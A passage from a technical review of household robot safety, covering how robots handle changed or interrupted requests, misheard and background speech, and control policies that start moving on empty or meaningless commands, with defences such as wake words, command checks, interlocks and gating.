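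The corrections also came early. Three chunks are 30 control steps, and LIBERO normally allows 300 for the tasks in the "different task" test. In many episodes, the arm had probably not picked anything up yet. The jump from 0.07 to 0.91 is good evidence that a robot should return to a familiar position before it follows a new order, but the evidence is much weaker for a robot that is already holding something.

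A robot that is late to undo a mistake is less likely to complete the request. Zhang and colleagues measured this on misheard requests, where a language model watching the robot had to detect the mistake on its own. When the robot retraced its movements as soon as the model first rewrote the command, Fast-WAM completed 96% of the requests and Cosmos Policy completed 100%. When the robot waited until the model reported that it was doing the wrong task, these figures fell to 56% and 76%. By then, the robot may already have moved an object that it could not put back by retracing its movements with an open gripper.

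Retracing every time the model rewrites a request would avoid the delay but sometimes undo useful progress. When the model only reworded an awkward request, retracing each time reduced Fast-WAM's success rate from 0.73 to 0.68. Each call to the model also took about eight seconds, during which the robot held still. An operator might well repeat herself or reach for the glass in that time.

### When retracing is unsafe

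RoboThink's undo would make the robot drop the full glass before it started back, because the gripper stays open throughout the reversed movement. SwitchVLA's rollback suits this case better. It learns from whole demonstrations in reverse, so the gripper should stay closed until the glass is back on the counter.

Even with the gripper closed, retracing works only if the robot's earlier actions are reversible. If the glass has already tipped, retracing won't put the water back and may take the robot through the spill. Retracing also makes no sense after the robot has poured a drink or handed something to a person, who would feel the robot trying to take it back.

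The path the robot retraces may also no longer be clear. An operator who says "no, the other cup" may step forward to point at it or reach for it herself. RoboThink replays its stored commands without running the policy, so new camera images do not change the movement. The simulated tabletop tests had no person within reach, so their high success rates are not evidence that retracing is safe near people.

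Reversed commands can also miss the starting position. Suppose a fault adds the same small offset $\delta$ to every movement. After $n$ commands $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and their reversal, the arm has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i+\delta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(-a_i+\delta)=2n\delta$$

Reversing a robot's commands cancels the intended movement, but movement errors still add up. In one RoboThink example, a fault pushed the hand about 1.6 centimetres to the left in a single chunk. At that rate, three chunks out and three back would leave the hand nearly 10 centimetres from where it began, far enough to miss the edge of a counter. The tests of changed requests had no such fault. Returning to measured joint positions instead of reversing commands would largely avoid this error.

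Before retracing its path, a robot should therefore check what it is holding, whether the path is clear now, and whether it has done anything since the start that it can't reverse. If retracing looks unsafe, it could put the glass on the nearest clear surface, or finish the delivery if the table is only a step away.

Wang and colleagues offer another way back, altering the policy's internal signals so that the policy itself moves the robot from its current state to a suitable starting pose for the new task. This raised task success from 3–26% to 47–65%, and they also tried it on a real arm. The robot does not have to repeat its old path, which may help when that path is blocked. A robot working near people would still need a separate check for them, because these rates measure only task success.

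### Choosing the moment and the place in the plan

A household robot often has several jobs waiting, so it also has to decide when to break off and where the new request belongs. Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, store the robot's plan as a list of steps and give each step one of three modes:

| Mode | When a new request can take effect | Example from their robot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once | Sorting items into baskets |
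| Safe point | At the next stable stage | Stacking cubes, after the robot releases each cube |
| Uninterruptible | Only after the step ends | Putting a ball into a can held in the other hand |

The robot must not be interrupted while it is holding the ball or the can, because it would drop the object. It uses the state of its gripper and a count of the stages it has completed to detect when it is safe to interrupt.

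A language model first matches each action in the request to a skill and a location, and the robot asks the user if either is unclear. The robot then finds the first visit to the right place in its remaining plan and considers every position for the new step within that visit. A language model rejects combinations that conflict and picks the most sensible order. If no visit fits, the request waits until later, but an urgent request goes first.

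If the operator says "bring the newspaper too" and the newspaper is on the table, the robot can deliver the water and pick up the newspaper on the same trip. The old steps must all stay in their original order, which is useful because language models that rewrite a whole plan tend to lose parts of it. In a text-only test, one such method dropped or reordered waiting steps in 84 of 120 household situations.

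CIRRA chose the intended response in 74.2% of these situations, compared with 44.2% for the best method that rewrote the plan. Most of its errors came from the small language model that interpreted the requests, and using a larger one raised the score to 91.6%. CIRRA scored 100% when the researchers supplied a perfect interpretation, but this result is less impressive because they had written the correct answers according to the same rules that CIRRA follows.

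But "bring me the newspaper *instead*" also cancels the earlier request, and CIRRA has no way to do that. It can combine a new request with the plan, queue it, do it first or ask a question. Even when the new request goes first, the robot then returns to its unfinished work, so the operator would get her newspaper and then a glass of water she no longer wanted. To handle real corrections, the system would need to be able to drop a job and decide what to do with the glass.

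Zhang and colleagues also tested CIRRA on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot worked at two tables and had eight manipulation skills. They ran 25 trials for each of five task combinations, with the new request arriving at a different point in each trial. CIRRA produced a fully correct schedule in 95.6% of trials on average, 32 percentage points more than the best comparison method.

The measure most closely related to safety is interruption compliance, the share of trials in which the robot interrupts its current step when the step's mode allows it. CIRRA scored 100%, and the comparison methods averaged at most 51.6%. Those methods had no access to the modes, so their low scores are partly a result of the study's design. Even so, the results show that a general language-model planner will not reliably find the right moment to interrupt a step without being told.

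Perfect compliance means only that the robot followed its labels, which may be wrong. CIRRA always labels walking "immediate", on the grounds that a robot can stop walking at any time. But a robot that stops suddenly with a full glass will probably spill it, and the Cassie tests showed that a change of command can also make a walking robot fall. CIRRA's label is fixed for each skill even though the danger depends on the robot's state. Cassie's classifier checks that state when a command arrives, so it would make sense to combine the two methods. The plan could mark the next safe point, and a check of the robot's body and the glass could confirm that it is safe.

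The trials don't show how often interruptions led to dropped objects, because compliance measures only timing. The researchers also excluded trials in which the robot failed to grasp an object. In the robot trials, even requests meant to go first had to wait for an uninterruptible step to end. That delay is reasonable for a request about a newspaper, but a command such as "stop, that's my hand" needs a separate route that doesn't wait for the step to end.

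### Going back to the first job

Sometimes the operator still wants the water. The robot then has to remember the unfinished job and find the glass again from wherever it is when the second job ends.

*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether simulated robots navigating through buildings can handle a new request partway through a task. A robot works through a list of places or objects to find, receives a more important request, carries it out and returns to the list. Some episodes have two interruptions in a row. In others, the interruption is itself interrupted. For example, a robot looking for water is sent to fetch the newspaper, and the doorbell rings before it has finished. After responding to the doorbell, the robot has to return to the newspaper before the water.

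To succeed, the robot must stop within 25 centimetres of a suitable position for viewing the target. The researchers' own method succeeded on 13.2% to 60.0% of its returns to an interrupted list, depending on the type of target and interruption. These rates are low, probably in large part because the robot has difficulty finding targets at all. Interruptions may not be the main reason, since the method did better on returning than it did overall in six of the nine combinations of target and interruption type.

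A second interruption didn't always lower the success rate. From the first return to the second, it fell from 53.8% to 38.7% on one set of targets but rose from 44.0% to 66.0% on another. When one interruption contained another, the method succeeded on only 1.9% of the inner returns on the hardest set, compared with 24.5% of the outer ones. Liu and colleagues also found that a higher overall score did not guarantee better recovery. On one set of targets, their method scored higher overall than the strongest comparison method (51.7% versus 49.6%) but lower on returns (49.0% versus 56.1%).

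This test is easier than the kitchen case in two ways. The robot always finishes its current step before it switches tasks, so it never has to put down a glass it is still delivering. It also receives the next instruction again when it returns, so it doesn't have to remember what was left to do. In a kitchen, the robot would have to keep track of the remaining steps itself and check them against the room, since somebody may have drunk the water while it was away.

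## Commands misheard in noise and background talk

A robot carrying a glass of water may also change course because its microphone picks up a television, a guest or a rattling dishwasher and its planner treats the resulting transcript as a new command. The hazards are the same as after a real correction, except that nobody in the room expects the robot to do anything new.

### How sound becomes a wrong command

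Speech recognition can confuse words that sound alike, such as "fifteen" and "fifty". It can also drop a word, so that "do not lift the pan" becomes an order to lift it.

*SpeechGym* (2026) tested voice agents, programs that act on spoken requests such as changing a customer's order, on the same tasks by speech and by text. Misheard values, such as one wrong digit in a zip code, occurred in 32% of the spoken runs and 2% of the text runs. In these cases the agent chose the right action but filled in the wrong detail. A robot arm told to lower a pan by fifteen centimetres could similarly lower it by the wrong distance.

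Short commands may be especially risky because they give speech recognition software little context. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (2026) tested 15 speech recognition models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on spoken street names. It found that models with low error rates on standard tests often fail on short utterances where a mistake can have serious consequences. Street names are harder to recognize than "stop" or "left", though, because there are so many of them.

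Some speech recognition software also invents text when nobody has spoken. It works by predicting likely words, so it can turn the hum of a fan into words. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek-Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) found that models intended for robots differ significantly in this tendency despite similar scores on standard benchmarks, so a designer can't use those scores to pick a safe one. Invented text can cause trouble even when it is nonsense, because some control policies start moving the robot anyway.

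A robot can also correctly transcribe speech that was not meant as a command for it. If a television character says "put that down", better speech recognition only makes the robot more likely to obey. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of mistake now limits voice agents more than mishearing does. It cites a preliminary test of a model that processes audio directly. The model picked the right action in 96–97% of ordinary cases, but when the same command came from a different speaker, it stayed silent only 1% of the time, even though it could in principle detect the change of voice.

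Finally, a robot's microphone can pick up the robot's own sounds. The motors are often closer to the microphone than the operator is, and they are loudest during fast movements, when a missed or falsely detected command can do a lot of damage. A robot that asks "Shall I put the glass down?" through its loudspeaker may also pick up the last four words as an order. Software can subtract the robot's voice from the recording, but echoes make this imperfect. Muting the microphone whenever the robot speaks would prevent this error, but the robot would then miss anyone who shouts "stop" while it is talking.

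*When Robots Mishear Us*, a paper from August 2026, found that speech recognition errors can lead AI models that control robots to accept and carry out harmful instructions. It combined simulated errors with two existing sets of safety tests for these models, SafeAgentBench and POEX. Some of the errors keep the structure of the sentence but make it ambiguous in a harmful way. A mild example would be "heat the soup" misheard as "heat the soap". Because the study simulated its errors, it does not show how often a robot in a noisy kitchen would mishear.

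### What tests on robots have measured

No recent robot study appears to report a robot's speech recognition error at several stated noise levels with its own motors running. That would be the most useful figure for a designer.

*Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (Telkes, Angleraud and Pieters, 2023) tested a robot arm's speech recognition system with one non-native English speaker, who said 16 commands ten times each. The system recognised all 160 utterances in a quiet room and 149 (93%) with background noise like that of a busy restaurant. In the noise, it recognised "open tool" and "close tool" least often, at 7 out of 10 times each, and "stop execution" all 10 times.

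An average of 93% therefore obscures the errors that matter most. A gripper holding a glass would drop it if the system mistook "close tool" for "open tool", although the results don't show whether the system confused the two commands or missed them. Telkes and colleagues give no decibel level. They limited the recogniser's vocabulary to words they expected in commands, which probably helped it recognise real orders but may also make it mistake a bystander's sentence for the closest matching command.

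*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* tested its arm, which waits for the closing word "execute", with three speakers who each read about 30 commands. It reports a mean accuracy of 97.9%, but the scores appear to count correct words rather than correct commands. If so, ten of the 87 spoken sentences contained one wrong word each, or about one command in nine. Such an error matters a great deal if the wrong word is "left" or "counterclockwise".

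The system recognised "STOP" every time, but each speaker seems to have said it only once. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% at 95% confidence. The study reports no test with background noise, and neither it nor Telkes and colleagues counted how often nearby talk set off a command. Both tests measure how well a system hears commands that people actually gave, which covers false rejects and substitutions but not false accepts.

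In *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, Cao, Moon and colleagues (2025) studied people interrupting a robot as it talked. 21 people worked through two tasks with a robot called Luna, including choosing items for surviving in a desert. The robot used a language model to judge whether an interruption was a sign of agreement, an offer of help, a question or an attempt to take over the conversation. It stopped talking at once if it heard its name or "stop".

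The robot handled 104 of 111 interruptions successfully. Cao and colleagues attribute most of the seven failures to speech recognition errors, but their breakdown includes only three such errors. In two of these the robot missed its name and kept talking, and in the third it misunderstood a question. Two other failures happened because the robot lost track of how much it had already said. The counts are too small to rank the causes with confidence.

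The 111 interruptions also exclude five that the robot never heard because the online speech recognition service stalled for 35 seconds. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate from 94% to 90%. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of conversation, but a robot arm that can't hear "stop" for half a minute has a serious fault, whatever the cause.

In four cases, the users tried again after the robot talked over them, and the second attempt always worked. Having to repeat an interruption is a small annoyance in a conversation, but when a robot's arm is moving, the second attempt may come too late.

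### Ordinary remarks mixed into an order

Background talk can also corrupt a real command. For example, an operator says "find a lid and put it on the black table" while someone else mentions an apple on the sofa, and the transcript includes both remarks.

Pugacheva, Moskalenko and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* by adding irrelevant text before or after typed orders. They tested five policies in simulation, four on LIBERO's tabletop tasks and one, LLARP, in a simulated home. Some additions were random remarks, either short (three to five words) or long (seven to ten). Others resembled the policy's usual orders. These included remarks about where an object was and orders the robot couldn't carry out, such as baking a pie. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the policies.

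| Policy and tasks | Order alone | Short random remark | Long random remark | Remark about an object's location | Impossible order added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 77.5 | 43.5 | 18.9 | 25.5 | 28.0 |
| π0, LIBERO-Goal | 91.5 | 77.9 | 44.8 | 55.6 | 59.6 |
| MoDE, LIBERO-Long | 95.5 | 91.8 | 80.3 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| LLARP, simulated home | 98.3 | 90.8 | 60.7 | 46.2 | 57.8 |

Pugacheva and colleagues summarise their results by saying that random remarks lower performance by under 10% and command-like remarks of the same length lower it by about 50%. LLARP's results fit this summary well, but OpenVLA lost 34 points on these tasks after a short random remark. Only five of the 14 combinations of policy and task set stayed within ten points of their original score after such a remark. The results better support the more general finding that longer remarks lowered scores more,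 and that command-like remarks usually lowered them more than random ones of the same length.

In one episode, LLARP was told to find a lid and move it to the black table, with the added remark "On the sofa there's an apple". The robot went to the sofa first. When it found no lid there, it wandered around the simulated home trying to pick up other objects. A success rate counts this as a failure, the same as a robot that stands still, but in a real home the wandering robot is more dangerous.

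As a remedy, the researchers put a language model in front of the policy. It received the whole text and three worked examples, and had to return only the core order. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, most policies regained their original success rates for every kind of addition except impossible orders. Even with impossible orders, OpenVLA recovered to 73.0% on the tasks in the table and LLARP to 94.9%. The best filter with 3 billion parameters did less well, bringing LLARP back to only 79% when the added remark was about an object's location.

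Impossible orders are probably the hardest to remove because they are still orders. Nothing in the words "bake a pie" shows that they came from a cooking programme. The test was also easier than filtering speech in a home, since every text contained one real order. If a television were playing in an empty room, the text would contain no real order, and the filter would have to return nothing.

Filtering can also remove information that matters. The filter deleted potentially useful information from 5% of the orders that people had reworded. If an operator says "bring me a glass, the one on the left is cracked", the second half looks like a remark about an object's location, but without it the robot could bring her the cracked glass and she could get cut.

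### How many false commands an hour

Suppose a microphone picks up $n$ background utterances an hour. A share $q$ of them resemble something the robot could do, and the robot acts on a share $f$ of those. The expected number of false commands an hour is

$$F = n \times q \times f$$

Latif and colleagues provide rough values for $f$. On recorded audio, voice agents without a separate check acted on 41% of speech addressed to someone else. The researchers then added a step that decides whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent, which reduced the figure to between 7% and 10%. The decision depends on who is speaking, whether they are talking to the agent, how clear the words are, whether the sentence is finished and how much harm a wrong action could do.

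A kitchen with the television on might produce 300 utterances an hour, of which 2% sound like possible orders. These two numbers are made up for illustration. They give six risky utterances an hour, so

$$F = 300 \times 0.02 \times 0.41 \approx 2.5 \qquad\qquad F = 300 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.6$$

Without the check, the robot acts on a false command about every 24 minutes. With it, these false commands are 1 hour 40 minutes apart at the 10% rate, or nearly two and a half hours apart at 7%, so the robot still acts on several over a day.

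Most false commands will do little harm, because the robot will be idle or doing something it can safely drop. The risk is highest during the few minutes when it is doing something it can't safely drop. Assuming the talk is spread evenly, a robot that carries hot soup for five minutes has about a 19% chance of receiving a false command in that time without the check, and 5% with it. Having the robot also ignore everything except "stop" for those five minutes would help more than a modest improvement in recognition.

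The check also leaves some valid requests unfulfilled. The agents served 83–85% of valid requests, assuming people successfully answered any clarifying question. An operator whose requests fail roughly one time in six might start repeating them more loudly. The tests used general voice agents, and a robot in a room with several people could do better or worse.

Extra microphones may help a robot tell who is talking to it. Latif and colleagues cite a test of smart glasses in which using several microphones to locate a voice raised the rejection rate for side talk from 85.4% to 93.9%, cutting the side talk accepted by more than half. Robots usually have more room for microphones than glasses do.

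### Wake words, buttons and closing words

A wake word, such as the robot's name, shortens the time in which the robot can mistake background talk for an order. In the kitchen example, suppose the operator gives five orders an hour and the robot listens for ten seconds after each wake word. It then accepts commands for only 50 seconds an hour, and false commands fall from 2.5 an hour to about 0.03, or one every 29 hours. This estimate is too low, because people tend to talk near the robot when someone is using it, and a television can set off the wake word by accident. Even so, few other defences reduce false accepts this much for so little effort.

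Requiring a wake word is a problem mainly for urgent orders. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the robot failed to detect its wake word in 4 of 47 interruptions. Some participants felt uncomfortable interrupting the robot with its name or "stop" because it seemed rude. In an emergency, people are more likely to forget the wake word and just shout.

Push-to-talk, where the microphone works only while the user holds a button, prevents almost all accidental activation. But the operator needs a free hand and has to be near the button. Someone who uses a robot arm because they can't move their own arms well may be unable to press it, and an operator across the room can't reach it in time to stop a spill. The microphone still picks up the television while the operator holds the button.

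A closing word such as "execute" marks the end of a command. It gives the operator time to correct herself, so that "fifty, sorry, fifteen, execute" can reach the planner as one order. The designers of the "execute" arm had previously used three seconds of silence for this. With a television on, the room might never be silent for that long, and a hesitant speaker might pause long enough to send an unfinished command.

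But "execute" doesn't mark where the order began. If the recogniser adds the television's last sentence to the transcript, the planner receives the kind of mixed text that Pugacheva and colleagues tested. Requiring a wake word at the start and a closing word at the end would make this less likely, though few people would tolerate saying both for every small request.

The "execute" arm releases its emergency stop when it hears "OKAY", which looks risky. Cao and colleagues counted 13 cases in which a user showed they were listening by saying something like "yeah" or "okay" while the robot was talking. Someone who has just stopped a robot arm may well say "okay, let me look at this" with their hand still near the gripper. A rarer word or a physical button would be a safer way to restart it.

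### Checking an order before the robot moves

A confidence threshold can catch garbled words, but it does badly with background speech, because a newsreader's clear speech will often score higher than an operator shouting over a vacuum cleaner. Raising the threshold could then reject the operator while still accepting the newsreader. The robot needs to estimate separately whether the speech was meant for it. Latif and colleagues found that this estimate and the speaker's identity were the two most useful inputs to their check.

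*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) checks the order itself. Its wheelchair-mounted robot arm responds to the wake phrase "Hey Rudi". A language model processes the recorded audio directly and fills in fixed fields for the request, including the object and its destination. For "Bring the cup up so I can drink", the object is the cup and the destination is the user's mouth.

A program with fixed rules then makes five checks:

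1. The form has the right fields and asks for a function the system supports.
2. The object and destination are both present and clear.
3. The arm has a policy trained for this task, and the task is authorised.
4. The controller is ready, the camera can see the object, and no interruption is in progress.
5. The speed, reach and size of each movement stay within set limits.

If the object or destination is missing or ambiguous, the system asks about it. If an order fails any other check, the system refuses it and the arm doesn't move. The system converts an order that passes into one of the exact sentences used in training, so the policy never receives free-form speech. This should remove the problem with stray remarks, provided the language model picks out the right request. However, the arm can only do tasks for which someone has recorded demonstrations and trained a policy.

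The system responded correctly to 55 of 60 spoken inputs, 20 of which were ambiguous or not meant for the robot. It completed 16 of 20 deliveries, and most of the failures were missed grasps. The first author spoke all 60 inputs, and the paper reports no test with background noise. It also doesn't report how many of the five errors led to a wrong order and how many to a needless refusal, which is the most important thing to know about a safety check.

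A misheard order can pass all five checks if it is a valid order. If the user says "cap" and the model interprets it as "cup", nothing looks wrong, because the cup is on the tray and the arm can fetch it. The rules are much better at stopping nonsensical orders than misheard ones that make sense.

VoiceGuard uses a small, separate detector on the device for "stop" and "pause". It listens all the time, needs no wake phrase or internet connection, and sends its signal straight to the arm's controller. It stopped the arm in all 20 trials, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds between the end of the word and the last joint movement. The "execute" arm, which uses an online transcription service, took 1.41 seconds on average. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel about 5 centimetres during the shorter delay and 35 during the longer one. The two studies may have measured the delay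 from different points, but the gap is large enough that processing the stop command on the device is clearly better.

Twenty successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The detector will presumably also react to "stop" spoken on television or by someone who wants to cause trouble. Xiao and Cossovich tested it while the arm was approaching its target, when a false stop does little harm. Freezing with a tilted cup of hot tea at the user's mouth would be more dangerous.

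### Why a robot cannot confirm everything

A robot can catch many of these mistakes by repeating an order back before acting on it. If it asks "Lift the pan, is that right?", an operator who said "Do not lift the pan" can correct it. If the order came from the television, nobody will answer, and the robot can carry on with what it was doing.

Showing the transcript on a screen is quicker than saying it aloud, but it affects how people talk to the robot. *Should robots display what they hear* (2025) examined two video fragments of people talking to a robot that displayed its transcripts. The display changed what the participants treated as "mutual understanding", and the paper warns against adding a display by default. An operator might also see the correct words on the screen and assume the robot has understood them.

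Confirmation takes time, however. If the question takes two seconds and the answer takes one, a robot running at Cassie's top test speed of 2 metres a second covers 6 metres before it obeys "turn left". The robot can also mishear the answer in the same noise. And a user who has to confirm 50 orders a day will probably start saying "yes" without listening, which removes most of the benefit.

Latif and colleagues give a rule for when to ask. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is what an authorised person wanted. A correct action brings a benefit $G$, a wrong one costs $C$, and asking costs $\kappa$. Acting at once is worth $pG-(1-p)C$ on average. If the question always settles the matter, asking is worth $G-\kappa$. The robot should therefore act without asking when

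$$p \ge 1-\frac{\kappa}{G+C}$$

Suppose a robot gains 1 point for fetching the newspaper, loses 1 point for fetching the wrong thing, and loses 0.1 points for asking a question. It should then act without asking if it is at least 95% sure it heard the command correctly. If the order is to pour boiling water and a mistake loses 19 points, the threshold rises to 99.5%, so the robot should nearly always ask.

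With "stop", the harm may happen while the robot is still asking. The question then wastes the entire benefit of stopping, so $\kappa=G$, and the threshold becomes

$$p \ge \frac{C}{G+C}$$

If stopping in time prevents 50 times as much harm as a needless stop causes, the robot should stop even when it is only 2% sure that someone told it to. It should also ask for confirmation before pouring boiling water, so it needs different confidence thresholds for different commands.

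The low threshold is justified only if false stops do little harm, which may not be true for a two-legged robot in mid-stride. If a needless stop does as much harm as a timely one prevents, the threshold rises to 50%, and the robot will ignore many faint or half-heard shouts that a tabletop arm would obey. A gentler way of stopping would reduce that harm and allow the robot to respond to more of these shouts.

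## Robots that start work on an empty or meaningless command

Noise in a room can also produce a transcript with no command, only a stray syllable or an empty line. The safe response is to do nothing. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave such inputs to six trained policies in simulation, and all six moved the robot's arm every time. Five often went on to complete a household task nobody had requested, such as turning on the stove.

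### Six policies in one simulated kitchen

The researchers used LIBERO-Goal, a part of the LIBERO tests in which all ten tasks take place in the same kitchen with the same objects. The tasks include putting a bowl on a plate and opening a drawer. They reused 200 starting scenes, with slightly different object positions, and the same random seeds for every kind of command, so any difference in behaviour came from the words. Each episode began with the arm at rest and lasted up to 300 steps.

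Every policy received the scene's normal order, empty text, the vague request "do something" and the nonsense string "xxx". After each step, a program checked whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks, whereas standard tests check only the requested task. An episode counted as a "non-start" only if the robot completed no task, touched nothing and moved its hand less than 5 centimetres.

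The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each policy completed the correct task when given a normal command, or any task when given one of the other inputs.

| Policy | Normal order | Empty text | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, researchers' version | 92.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 68.0 | 64.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0 | 43.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
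| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The robots started moving in all 3,600 episodes without a real command. SmolVLA's low scores are therefore misleading. With empty text, its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. With "do something", it touched nothing in 153 episodes, but in those its hand typically travelled 42 centimetres, far enough to knock over a glass.

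With empty text, each policy performed some tasks more often than others. π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 of 200 episodes, and the researchers' version of GR00T turned on the stove in 45. When the researchers reran the GR00T policies on empty text with a different random seed, the same scene led to the same outcome only 47% to 65% of the time. A robot that does nothing worrying in one test of an empty command could therefore easily turn on the stove in the next.

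The researchers tested some other inputs only on the GR00T policies. When the order named an object that wasn't there, such as a refrigerator, their own version completed a task in 63.5% of episodes. With impossible orders like "eat the cream cheese", the two versions completed a task in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes. Remarks like "the coffee is hot" had a similar effect, which is worrying for a robot that hears conversation all day.

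All of these results come from one simulated kitchen, and the researchers did not measure harm. The rates could be quite different in a real kitchen, but a policy that never held still in simulation seems unlikely to do so reliably there.

### Why the picture can be enough

As with policies that ignore a changed order, a likely cause is that each training scene often comes with one usual task. *APT* (2026) gives a short mathematical argument for why training then favours a policy that ignores the words. If $v$ is the picture, $l$ the instruction, $a$ the action and $H$ the remaining uncertainty, then

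$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, l) \le H(l \mid v)$$

The left side is how much the instruction helps predict the action once the policy has the picture. It can't exceed the right side, which is how uncertain the instruction is given the picture. If every picture with a soup can comes with "put the soup in the basket", the right side is zero and the words add nothing. If ten orders are equally common in the same kitchen, the right side is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so the words can add up to that much information about the action.

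Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies in both situations by replacing the whole command with an unrelated sentence. As the explanation predicts, the policies still completed the original task in 49% to 87% of episodes on LIBERO-Object, where the scene is enough to identify the task, but in only 4% to 12% on LIBERO-Goal, where it isn't.

In *Ground, Guide, Act*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two policies an empty instruction in LIBERO-Object scenes. OpenVLA-OFT still lifted the scene's usual object in 90% of its 50 episodes, and OpenWAM did so in 92% of its 50. In tests on real robot arms, Jiang and colleagues named a different object within reach, but two policies still went for the usual one in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

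But having one usual task per scene can't fully explain why robots start work on an empty command, because the kitchen that Jang and colleagues used has ten. The two GR00T policies usually followed commands there, completing another task in the same scene in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes when told to do it, yet they also started work on empty text. The robots in Jiang and colleagues' LIBERO-Goal tests may well have been doing other tasks, so their low success rates probably don't mean that they stayed still.

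Jang and colleagues point to a gap in the training data. Every demonstration shows a robot carrying out a task, and some datasets leave out the moments when it is stationary, so the policy was never trained on an example where waiting was the right response. This gap seems to better explain why the robot starts at all, while the usual task helps explain what it does next.

The policy's design matters too. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) trained several policies on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. After the swap, π0 and π0.5 did the task that matched the angle rather than the one ordered in 99% and 100% of episodes. SmolVLA never did this, but it completed the ordered task in only 10% of episodes. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found a different shortcut in some other policies. The instruction did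 change where the arm went, but the arm went to where the named object had been in training, even if the object had since moved.

Gerigk and colleagues also changed the training so that visual cues became a less reliable guide to the task. This cut π0's rate of following the camera angle from 99% to zero and raised its success rate from zero to 48%. The change probably wouldn't prevent unintended starts, because the GR00T policies already chose the right task from the words and still moved when given no words.

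The policies seem to detect that the words are missing. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) measured activity inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on recorded robot data. Activity in both models changed strongly when the text was empty but comparatively little when it named an absent object. The study ran no robots, so it doesn't show how these internal changes affect a whole task.

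### Blocking movement when no command is present

The simplest defence is to tell the policy to wait. Jang and colleagues put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of each command. This stopped none of the six policies from moving without a task, and it cut SmolVLA's success rate on normal commands from 75.5% to 1.0%.

A more dependable option is an interlock, a rule outside the policy that blocks movement unless a command is present. The researchers calculated its effect from episodes they had already run. Across the six policies, it would have prevented all 580 tasks completed in 1,200 episodes with empty text. It would not have stopped the 615 tasks triggered by "do something" or the 597 triggered by "xxx", because any text counts as a command.

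An interlock like this works well if an operator types or confirms every command. It is easy to add and doesn't block real commands, so there is little reason to leave it out. But it does little for a robot with an open microphone, since speech recognition often turns noise into text. It also checks only that a command has arrived, then lets the policy run for the rest of the task.

### Comparing the command with empty text

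The researchers' third defence is a gate that tests whether the command makes any difference to what the robot is about to do. It works in four steps:

1. When a command arrives, the policy plans two action chunks from the same picture and the same random seed, one for the command and one for empty text.
2. The gate measures the distance $d$ between the two chunks.
3. If $d$ is above a threshold $\tau$, the robot carries out the command.
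4. Otherwise, the arm holds still for the whole episode with its gripper open.

If a chunk has $K$ steps, the distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\frac{a_{k,j}(l)-a_{k,j}(\varnothing)}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

where $a_{k,j}(l)$ is part $j$ of the movement planned for step $k$ under the command $l$, and $\varnothing$ stands for empty text. Dividing by $\sigma_j$, the usual spread of that part, stops large movements from swamping small ones. For empty text the two chunks should be identical, so the gate also does the interlock's job.

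The threshold $\tau$ depends on how much a policy's plans vary by chance. For each policy, the researchers took 50 starting scenes and had it plan the normal order ten times in each, with a different random seed every time. This gave 45 pairs of chunks per scene, and 2,250 distances between paired chunks in all. They set $\tau$ so that 95% of these distances fell below it.

The gate worked well for five of the six policies, holding the arm still on 96% to 100% of the empty, vague and nonsense inputs and wrongly blocking at most 5% of normal orders. For the researchers' version of GR00T, the threshold $\tau$ was 1.179. The median distance was well below this for "xxx" (0.175) and "do something" (0.227), and well above it for normal orders (2.670). The researchers set the thresholds partly on the same scenes they used for testing, so new scenes might give somewhat worse results.

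With π0.5, the gate let through 34.0% of the "xxx" episodes (false accepts) and blocked 22.0% of normal orders (false rejects). The blocked orders came mainly from three tasks, including putting the bowl on the plate, which is what π0.5 usually does with no order at all. This is a weakness of the method itself. If an operator asks for what the robot would have done anyway, her command doesn't change what the robot does, so the gate treats it as noise.

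The researchers didn't test the gate on reworded orders or on orders for absent objects. A rewording that the policy handles correctly should produce much the same movements as the original and pass, while one it can't interpret might look like noise and be blocked. Orders for absent objects would probably pass quite often, since Wulff and Cangelosi found that naming an absent object affected GR00T about as much as using a synonym.

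More seriously, the gate would block many real corrections to a robot that is well into a task, because the robot's next movements hardly depend on the order by then. Jang and colleagues compared the chunks that GR00T planned for different normal orders from the same picture. At the start of an episode, 11.1% of the pairs were closer together than $\tau$. By step 75, when the arm had usually touched something, 94.6% were. The gate would also make the robot drop a full glass, because its way of holding still opens the gripper.

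### A meaningless syllable and a cup

Suppose a robot stands idle at a counter with a cup and a plate in front of it. The dishwasher rattles, and speech recognition transcribes the sound as "ksh".

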